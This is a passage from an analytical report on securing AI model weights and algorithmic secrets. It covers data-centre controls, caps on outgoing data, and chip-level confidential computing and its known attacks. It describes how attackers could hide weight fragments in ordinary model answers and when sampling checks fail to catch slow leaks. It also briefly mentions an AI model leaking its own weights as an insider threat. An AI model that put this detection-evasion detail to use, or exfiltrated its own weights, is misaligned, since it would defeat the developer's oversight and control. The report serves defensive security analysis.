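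The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. If so, data from a model Anthropic released on 9 June went into a free rival that was gaining users in the United States by 10 September. The agencies don't say how much data Moonshot used, and Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaigns mentions Opus models rather than Fable.

### Whether a few months' lead justifies years of security work

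These delays raise an objection to protecting weights at great expense. If an open-weight model will match a closed one in four months, a thief gains at most four months by stealing the closed model on its release day, and at most two by stealing it two months later. Securing a data centre against the most capable states could take years, while each model's weights would lose most of their value within a year.

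Protecting weights is worth more over several generations of models than over one. A secure data centre protects every model kept there, and each new one is months ahead of anything a thief could download. A spy with lasting access to an unprotected data centre could take each new model and keep up with the developer.

The copies also perform worse than the originals, and the gap is larger on unfamiliar tasks than on popular tests. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.5 times the compute, and a ten-month lead to about 9.5 times. The ten-month lead would nearly equal the leaders' advantage in chips.

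Developers may never sell access to some models. Epoch AI lists this as a limit on distillation, since rivals need a model's answers to train on. The open-weight comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so open-weight models may trail a company's best internal model by more than either estimate. Theft may then be the only quick way to get a restricted model's abilities.

How much a few months' delay matters depends on what the model can do. Anthropic at first held back its Mythos-class models because they were so good at finding flaws in software. Even a few months gives defenders time to find and fix such flaws with the same tools, and a theft would cut that time short. But the delay is temporary. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks, able to build a complete working attack. If a model speeds up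 AI research, its developer can use a few months' lead to build a better successor, so a short lead may help it gain a longer one.

The objection still applies to most models that developers sell, including older models, small cheap ones, and any whose useful abilities an open-weight model already matches. Ordinary good security is enough for these. A developer can also relax the protection of a stronger model once open-weight models match it, unless its weights would still reveal valuable methods. The objection is less clearly right for the best model on general sale, because rivals can copy some of its abilities through the API but may need most of a year to match the rest. It is weakest for models that developers withhold from the public, especially those unusually good at cyberattacks or AI research.

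## Keeping weights inside the data centre

Because a weights file is large, a developer can help protect it by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre. The developer can also keep the file in few places and give few people access to it. Most of these techniques already exist, but each slows some researchers' work.

The fullest public description of such a system is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force. Security engineers from leading AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists contributed. The draft is meant to stop attacks by the strongest states, so it takes each measure to an extreme. Developers worried about weaker attackers can adopt milder versions.

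### Six steps and what they cost researchers

The developer starts by gathering all copies of the weights, including backups, on a few servers, because each extra copy has to be guarded too. The SL5 standard puts them in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Only work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, such as training, running the model, and studying its internal workings. Enclaves at different sites can't connect to each other over a network, so staff have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. This would be hardest on developers that spread one training run over several sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The Task Force concedes that training across sites may not be feasible under this rule.

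The next step is to cut the number of people with access, since a spy could bribe, threaten or deceive any of them. The draft standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter a secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The secure areas have no wireless devices and almost no windows. They include every office from which staff can reach the protected network, so the draft, taken literally, would require top-level vetting or an escort for every researcher who uses that network. The Task Force doubts whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. But government clearances would again raise the problem Brundage describes, that many of the most important staff are not American citizens.

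Several people should then have to approve any transfer of the weights, so that one dishonest employee or hacked account isn't enough to move them. Under the SL5 standard, at least one approver must hold the highest clearance. A developer can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key among the approvers so that none of them can unlock the file alone, and can rotate the approvers to make collusion harder. These approvals slow transfers, which matters most in an emergency.

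Most staff can work through narrow interfaces that accept requests and return results without exposing the weights. Servers inside an enclave run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and the standard bans interactive coding there. This would most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings. They often try a few lines of code, look at the result and try again, but the company would have to test and sign each new version. To reduce the disruption, the standard lets researchers and AI agents run unreviewed experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network, away from the weights.

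The standard also requires a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data, so that the limit still holds if an attacker has beaten the other defences undetected. Everything researchers take out of the enclave counts towards this cap. They can use less of it by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, sending summaries instead of full results, or moving data-intensive work into the enclave.

Finally, the developer hires attackers to try to steal the weights, because outsiders may find gaps its own staff have overlooked. Researchers lose some time to the tests and the repairs that follow. If the hired attackers fail, the developer can be reassured only about attackers of similar strength. A small team with a few months can imitate a criminal gang, but not the largest state operations.

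### How long a model takes to leave

The effect of a cap is easy to calculate:

time to remove a model = file size ÷ usable outgoing data per day

"Usable" means the part of the outgoing data allowance that a thief could fill with weights without being stopped. With no other checks, this could be the whole allowance.

| Usable outgoing data per day | 1-terabyte model | 5-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
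| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day | 5 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 50 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 500 days |
| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years | 13.7 years |

Compressing the weights shortens all of these times.

The right cap on outgoing data depends on how long the weights stay valuable. Open-weight models match the best closed ones after roughly four to ten months, so a thief who needs 300 days to copy the weights gains little in most cases. For a one-terabyte model, the cap would then be about 3.3 gigabytes a day. At 2 kilobytes per message, this allows about 1.7 million messages a day, which might suit a model that only the company's own staff use. A public service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, or 500 million such messages, couldn't operate under this cap.

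AI agents make it harder to fit even internal use under a cap on outbound data. If 1,000 researchers each ran agents that wrote ten million tokens a day, the agents would produce about 40 gigabytes of text daily, at four bytes per token. A cap high enough to let all of that text out would also let a one-terabyte model out in 25 days.

All the sites that hold a copy have to share one allowance, because ten sites with 10 gigabytes each could let out 100 gigabytes between them. This is another reason to keep copies in few places. Caps also do little to protect small models, since a 30-gigabyte model could leave in 43 minutes at 1,000 gigabytes a day. The SL5 standard therefore requires other controls where the weights are not much larger than the data that has to leave.

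### Checking a sample of answers

A developer that sells access to a model can't cut its outgoing data to a few gigabytes, but it can try to reduce the part that a thief could use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this against an attacker who has taken over the servers that run the model and tries to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers.

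The defence relies on a model's answers being largely reproducible. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should produce nearly the same text. The developer therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, picks some answers at random, and checks them on a separate, trusted server. If someone has altered an answer to carry hidden data, it will differ from what the model should have produced.

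Honest answers also differ slightly between runs, because small rounding differences can tip a close choice between two tokens. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could vary in this way, so the check cannot rule out all hidden data. If the trusted server would accept *k* different tokens at one position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden data, which is zero when it would accept only one token. The sum over all positions is an upper bound that holds whatever the attacker does, as long as the check itself is sound.

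For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the bound was less than 0.5 per cent of what the outgoing text could otherwise carry. At that rate, a thief sending out a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic could take less than 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would last more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure makes sense only with gigabytes. A thousand gigabits is 125 gigabytes, and at that rate a terabyte would take eight days to leave. The paper also gives two figures for false positives, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The figure is below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. The graphs show the rate in per cent, so the lower figure is probably intended.

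Checking an answer takes much less computation than running the model a second time. The trusted server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, which uses the chips about three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer one token at a time. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, checking 460 gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Raising an alarm may require more than one such answer, and a 99 per cent chance of including at least 100 would take 12,460 checks.

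The 200-day figure holds only if the attacker cannot control the trusted server, change the logs or predict which answers the developer will check, and if the weights have no other way out, such as a developer's computer or a backup. Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts, and did not test speculative decoding, which many commercial services use to speed up their models. They present the check as one defence among several.

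### The problem of false alarms

Even a very low false-positive rate causes trouble when a service produces billions of tokens. At a rate of 0.01 per cent per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one falsely flagged token.

Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. On four open-weight models, 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers set off a false alarm. The rule also missed one type of simulated attack completely. Developers therefore need a better way to combine evidence, but the result doesn't undermine Rinberg and colleagues' bound on hidden data, because they never proposed this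 rule.

Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 if it doesn't. The value *q* is a cautious estimate, from trusted traffic, of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as unlikely.

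If the server is honest and *q* is not too low, the score has no tendency to rise. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of it ever reaching 200 to at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. The chance that *q* is too low adds at most another 0.5 per cent, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

None of the honest streams set off this alarm. The method caught the attack that the simple rule had missed in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It did much worse against a better-informed attacker who leaked data slowly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-day figure, it caught none of these attacks within 250 answers.

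The fastest leak it missed on that model carried about 0.03 bits per token. At four bytes per token and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, that is roughly one gigabyte a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years. The same leak could carry 50,000 lines of code in about three minutes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that such slow rates may hold back the theft of weights but don't prevent the theft of small secrets. Such checks therefore fit Brundage's plan to protect weights, but they can't replace separate protection for algorithmic secrets.

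The limit on false alarms holds only while the traffic resembles the trusted traffic that the developer used to set *q*. If users' requests or the software that runs the model change, the developer may have to set *q* again. The share of honest answers with at least one mismatch ranged from 41 to 87 per cent across models, so a developer can't simply copy another company's settings.

### What Anthropic has promised

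Anthropic began capping outgoing data as part of the protections it announced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also lists approval by two people, control over the software on staff computers, and formal procedures for changing systems. "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own category, distinct from RAND's SL3. The security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic expected the first version to be imperfect.

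Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to maintaining or improving on the ASL-3 protections. It separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. For these models, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but does not commit to reaching that level alone.

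Anthropic's own plans for such models include ambitious research projects, which it calls "moonshots", on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It said in April 2026 that it had launched these projects. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under earlier, stricter versions of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It has kept some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Brundage made a similar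 point about security spending, but concluded that companies and governments should share the cost.

SL4 may also be too low for these models, because it isn't meant to stop the few operations a state cares about most. A model that could do the work of a leading company's research staff would be an obvious target for such an operation. The SL5 Task Force treats protecting a company that is close to fully automating AI research as a main reason to have SL5.

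### What SL3 and SL5 require

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) and the SL5 standard each list the controls for one level of the scale. Both adapt the same US government catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use.

| | SL3 framework | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | March 2026 (version 0.1) |
| Attackers | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
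| Contents | 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack routes | A partial first draft, limited to measures that need years of preparation |
| Time needed | Six to 12 months, in stages | Preparation for 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch on |

The difference in time comes mainly from buildings, hardware and people. A company can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to meet the SL5 standard, which calls for shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and alarms on all sides. The chips need security features that current products lack, including some of the protections known as confidential computing. Chip designers take years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them early. The company also has to inspect its hardware for tampering and screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt its models. The Task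 Force admits nobody yet knows how to screen data reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

The building rules also depend on what the developer wants to protect. The Task Force would draw on US rules for rooms that hold classified information. It would apply one selection of them if the concern is theft of weights and encryption keys, and another if the concern also includes sabotage or theft of algorithmic secrets. A developer therefore has to decide before building whether its algorithmic secrets need this protection.

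The SL5 network's largest commercial drawback is that it has no connection to the outside world. Staff can use a protected model, but the company can't sell access to it over the internet. Brundage had hoped that weights could be as secure as internet encryption keys and just as widely useful. The SL5 draft instead assumes that the most valuable models will provide their value through research inside the company. A company that also wants to sell access to a model would have to accept weaker protection or find another design.

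The connections between protected sites are a weak point. The standard requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection, but the Task Force is unsure whether even this would stop a state. In early December 2026, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted data to read later. Weights are less worth storing this way than diplomatic messages, because most models lose much of their value within a year.

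### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The ratings cover whole companies, so a particular model could have stronger protection.

According to ProtoThema, Anthropic told the Financial Times that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security for government and industry to handle together. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Experts who spoke to the newspaper also wanted closer cooperation with the US government, which has classified information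 about what foreign spies can do.

If the ratings are right, the companies can resist most criminals but have no good reason to expect to stop a determined state. An operation in RAND's next class of attack, OC4, has a budget of up to $10 million, while training one of the most powerful models takes billions of dollars in investment. Stealing a model could therefore cost a state less than a hundredth of what building its own would, whereas Brundage wanted theft to cost much more.

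Some attempts could fail despite the low price. A cap on outgoing data can still slow a capable attacker, and a shortage of chips would limit what some states could do with a stolen model. But a government that wants the model for cyberattacks may need only a few servers.

Finishing the SL3 controls would take a company up to a year and would still leave it vulnerable to ordinary state operations. SL5 is not due until 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The weights that states would most want to steal may therefore exist before any company can protect them.

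## Using chips themselves to protect weights

Vetted staff and caps on outgoing data protect weights best in a building that the developer controls. But developers also run models on machines that other companies own, and an intruder can take over a server even in a guarded building. Confidential computing addresses both problems by building protection into the processors, so that whoever controls the machine can't read the weights. Governments are interested in some of the same hardware because it could help them locate AI chips and perhaps restrict how owners use them.

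### How confidential computing protects weights

In an AI server, ordinary processors (CPUs) manage the work that the GPUs do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how the two form one protected area on servers with Intel CPUs and Nvidia's B200 chips. A developer can use this area to protect a model in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the server and keeps the key somewhere else. Anyone who steals a disk or a backup gets only unreadable data.
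2. The server starts a "confidential virtual machine", a sealed-off section of the computer whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the GPUs start in a matching mode. The CPU and GPUs then produce attestations, which are signed reports of what they are running. Each signature traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved software. It sends the key only if everything matches.
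4. Software inside the protected area decrypts the weights. The hardware encrypts them again whenever they travel between the CPU and a GPU.
5. Answers leave through software that the developer has approved. This software can cap their volume or log them for later checks, but the developer has to add those functions, because confidential computing doesn't include them.

This arrangement prevents a cloud company's administrators from reading the weights, even if they have full control of the machine's ordinary software. It also prevents other customers on the same machine, and intruders who have taken over its operating system, from reading them. Without it, any of these people could copy the weights from memory while the model ran.

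Chip-based protection does not stop someone who controls the key server or can add a malicious program to the approved list. Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program with a serious flaw still passes. Customers can still distil the model from its answers. The model itself may also be a risk, because a model that tried to leak its own weights would already be inside the protected area. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies should treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider threat.

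Confidential computing can also hide a developer's code from a cloud operator, but it can't protect methods that employees know.

### What has changed since Brundage's essay

In March 2025, Brundage complained that the available confidential computing features did not scale to the weights of production models and had not been tested enough to be trusted against serious attackers. Chip makers have largely solved the scaling problem for running models, but not for training them.

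Large models were harder to protect because they need several linked chips. With Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, a customer could either protect a single chip or take over a whole group and treat the links between its chips as private. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that the operator of a Blackwell B300 server could divide its eight chips into protected groups of one, two, four or eight.

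Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights fits inside one protected group. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the 72 GPUs would hold 13 terabytes. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

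Asad and Grunseid measured the cost by running the same work on the same B200 server with the protection on and off:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip with standard software | 35–39% |
| Running a model on one chip with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four chips, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips, tuned | About 3% |
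| Running it on eight chips with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training a model of about 40 billion weights on eight chips | 10–13% |

The calculations take almost exactly as long as before. The delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between processors, and standard software makes this worse by moving data often and in small pieces. Yin and Wang found the same cause on B300s, where models ran 13 to 27 per cent slower. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the lost speed in one test. A better loading program cut the loading time for a model of about 63 gigabytes from 287 seconds to 8.4. At those rates, a one-terabyte model would take about 75 minutes to load with the ordinary program and just over two minutes with the better one.

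Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and many of the B300 figures come from single runs. But both pairs attribute the losses to the same cause and report large losses as well as small ones, so the low figures for well-tuned systems are believable.

A developer with 100,000 chips would lose the work of about 3,000 of them at a 3 per cent slowdown. In training, it would lose the work of 10,000 or more, an estimate based on tests on a single server. Large training runs use many servers, and confidential mode blocks the fastest way of moving data directly between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this restriction. They expect a future hardware standard to remove it, but that standard wasn't available on the system they tested.

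Some smaller gaps remain. Confidential mode switches off the tools engineers use to see in detail how a GPU spends its time, because those tools could leak protected data. On B300 servers, customers can't verify the software that sets up the links between chips, so they have to trust the operator with it. Nvidia's features protect only the copies of a model that run on Nvidia's chips, so a developer such as Anthropic would need equivalent protection on the other companies' chips it uses.

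### Attacks on protected hardware

Brundage's second complaint still stands. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack extracted a key Intel's system uses to certify attestations and bypassed a defence AMD had added against an earlier kind of attack.

Someone with such a key could make an unprotected computer look protected, and the developer's key server might then send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. Strong protection in the GPU would not help, because the deception would happen before the weights reached the GPU.

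TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, both require someone to install a device inside the machine. Intel and AMD responded that these features are not designed to stop attacks by people with physical access. AMD has introduced partial protections against some memory attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a full fix requires changes to processor hardware and that waiting for one was not realistic in 2026.

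*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan. The attack extracted the secret from which the processor derives the keys that sign its attestations. Because that secret is built into the chip, the manufacturer can't issue an update to replace it. A developer can configure its key server to reject EPYC Milan processors, but this helps only if the developer learns about the weakness before an attacker uses it.

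As of 2026, confidential computing protects much better against a dishonest administrator or a remote intruder than against a skilled attacker who can open the server. Brundage expected that protecting weights would require "guns, guards, and gates" even with well-designed chips, and the attacks support that view.

### Features for governing chips

An attestation identifies the chip a developer is dealing with. A government could use the same kind of signed message to check whether an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be.

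The usual proposal measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets an answer within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away.

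Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to detect that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but not that it has moved to a neighbouring data centre or across the narrow strait to Malaysia. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so it does little about remote rental. Well-resourced adversaries might be able to fake a chip's location, for example by extracting the secret key the check relies on and using it to answer from another machine.

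Researchers have proposed features that would do more than report a location:

- Expiring licences would let a chip run at full speed only for a set time or a set number of calculations. The owner would then need a new licence, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A smuggled chip would slow down or stop when its licence ran out, even if it never connected to the internet.
- Limits on linking would let a chip exchange data quickly with only a small, fixed group of others. This would obstruct large training runs but hardly affect someone running stolen weights on a single server.
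- Guarantee processors would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and check its work against agreed rules. For example, one could certify that a training run had stayed below a certain size without revealing the data or the weights. Opening the case would destroy the processor's keys.

Blackwell servers already divide linked chips into groups, but the server's operator sets these up with software it controls. A limit that holds against the operator would need much stronger protection. Guarantee processors would also have to withstand physical attack by their owners for years, which the CPUs in the TEE.fail research did not.

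### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

The US Chip Security Act would not require any of those three features. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version would not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it would let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

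The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or of monitoring the owner's inventory. It is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

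The March text gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline and becomes law in December, the rules could arrive as late as December 2027. Rehman (2026), a non-lawyer, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is too slow. Rehman also notes that the text allows "periodic" inspections in place of electronic checks, and wants random visits because owners can prepare for inspections they know are coming.

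The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but Nvidia's engineers seem to have disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but the company was already offering customers a product that does much of the tracking the bill would require.

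That product is Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that data-centre operators install on their servers. TechInformed reports that the software estimates chips' locations from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. It also uses the attestation technology from Nvidia's confidential computing. Each chip signs a report on its state, and an Nvidia service compares the report with the expected values, daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence supports these signed reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can only monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, so it is less useful against smuggling of those chips.

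Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional when the company introduced it in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the world's AI chips. Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company did not disclose any penalty for refusing.

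A smuggler won't install the software, so inspectors would learn most from chips that never report or suddenly stop reporting. To use that information, they would need a record of who bought each chip and a way to visit the site. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers itself.

### What the two uses share and where they conflict

Protecting weights and governing chips rely on much of the same hardware:

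| | Protecting weights | Governing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the chip's secret key | Signs the report that unlocks a model | Signs the report that identifies or locates the chip |
| Who checks the report | The model's developer | The manufacturer or a government |
| Whom the chip must resist | Intruders and whoever operates the server | The chip's owner |
| What happens if a check fails | The developer withholds the model's key | Inspectors investigate, or a licensed chip could slow down or stop |

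Money spent on better tamper resistance would therefore help with both. Research that finds weaknesses in attestation is useful to both as well.

The conflict is over whom the hardware serves. A developer that owns its chips wants confidential computing because it protects the developer's property. The developer gains nothing directly from a licence that can expire, and might lose a data centre's output if a renewal failed. When chips are rented, confidential computing serves the customer and already restricts the chips' owner, who can't see what the customer is running.

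This privacy can also help a thief, who could rent protected servers and run a stolen model on them. The cloud company could still check who was paying and how many chips they used, which are the facts that the November 2026 export rule depends on. But it could not tell a stolen model from a legal one unless customers agreed to a further check, such as the limited certificates that a guarantee processor might provide.

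### An American model in a foreign data centre

Suppose an American developer rents ten eight-chip Blackwell servers from a company in Malaysia to give customers there faster service. Each server runs a copy of a trillion-weight model, so anyone who breaks into one gets the whole model.

The developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps its key server in the United States. The key server accepts attestations only from those ten servers, so an attacker can't use a signing key extracted from another machine to get the model. The developer can also refuse to send the decryption key to a server that seems to have moved, so a thief who carried one away and restarted it would not get the weights.

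If one of the Malaysian company's administrators tries to copy the weights from memory, the chips' protections should prevent it. A contract could only forbid the attempt and let the developer sue afterwards. VentureBeat similarly argues that customers can replace trust in a cloud provider's promises with cryptographic checks.

The chips are much less dependable against a technician who opens a server during repairs, so the developer needs guards. Because someone else owns the building, the contract has to give the developer the right to post them. It should also name the building, require two people at any repair and let the developer inspect without notice. Keeping two guards on duty at all hours takes at least nine full-time employees, while a 3 per cent slowdown on 80 chips loses the work of about two and a half chips. Physical security is likely to be the more expensive part of the arrangement,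 at least at a small site.

Location checks do little to protect weights from a thief who copies the model and leaves the chips in place, because the chips continue to report the right location. The checks mainly help the US government confirm that nobody has resold the hardware.

The hardest case is an order from the host country's government to hand over a running server. Local guards would probably have to obey, and the contract would be of little use. The developer could refuse to issue new keys, and cutting the power would clear the decrypted weights from memory. But officials could keep the server running while specialists tried to extract the weights, and the published attacks suggest that a capable state might succeed.

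The choice of which model to place abroad therefore matters as much as the protections around it. A developer loses little by placing a model abroad once open-weight models have nearly caught up with it, but has good reason to keep a model at home if a foreign state would go to this much trouble to get it.

### Objections and replies

Features that let outsiders check a chip could also give them hidden access to it. Nvidia made this argument against earlier proposals for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia also told Wccftech that its location software has no kill switch.

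Nvidia has published the source code for the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers, and says this part can read data but can't change the server's settings. Customers can check that, but they can't inspect everything inside the chip in the same way. The objection is much stronger against expiring licences, which deliberately include a way to disable the chip. A hacker or a government that controlled the licensing key could threaten every data centre that relied on it.

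Chip makers also fear losing sales. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, describes a letter supporting the bill from GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. The three companies predicted that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would benefit, since they develop such technology.

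The size of either effect is unknown. In the short term, large buyers have few alternatives to American chips, and a daily report on location seems unlikely to change many purchasing decisions. A feature that let the US government shut down a foreign data centre would give buyers a stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

The last objection is that these protections depend heavily on a few manufacturers' keys and checking services. An attacker who stole a manufacturer's main signing key could make a false attestation from any machine look genuine. Giving each chip its own key limits the damage if an attacker extracts one chip's key, but not if they steal the manufacturer's. An outage at a checking service could also stop servers from restarting, though those that already held their keys could keep running.

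A developer can reduce this dependence by running its own key server, accepting only machines it has registered, and changing the models' encryption keys regularly. An attacker who deceived the key server from outside the data centre would still have to get the encrypted weights out, so the developer also needs limits on outgoing data that don't rely on the same chips.

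## Choosing which algorithmic secrets to protect, and how strictly

Encrypted memory and caps on outgoing data do little to protect a method that an employee can explain in conversation. To protect a method, a developer has to control who learns it, where they discuss it and what happens when they leave. Those controls interfere with researchers' daily work, so few companies could practically apply the strictest ones to everything they know.

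### What each level requires

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the measures a company would probably need at each of their five insight security levels. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Examples of measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Keep internal test models off the public internet; run software that detects intruders; name methods explicitly in confidentiality agreements | Very little |
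| ISL2 | Encrypt every device that holds sensitive methods; share research only with teams that need it; follow a set procedure when staff leave | Little, since most of this is ordinary good practice |
| ISL3 | Divide research into formal compartments with codewords; monitor staff accounts for unusual behaviour; ban personal devices and USB drives | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| ISL4 | Cut sensitive networks off from the internet; approve foreign travel in advance; shield rooms against radio signals and eavesdropping | Changes how the company operates |
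| ISL5 | Employ only people with government-standard vetting; ban remote work; possibly house staff on site | Severe, and may need government help and years of preparation |

Most companies with valuable methods could reach ISL2 quickly, and many may already have. ISL3 is stricter but still resembles what defence contractors do.

At ISL4, staff must also report personal relationships that might expose them to pressure, and security teams review what they publish. People in powerful roles must take holidays, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice any misuse. The company may also set "canary traps" by giving different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that it can tell whose copy leaked if one turns up outside.

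Every level from ISL2 upward includes compartmentalisation. RAND's researchers illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

- With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
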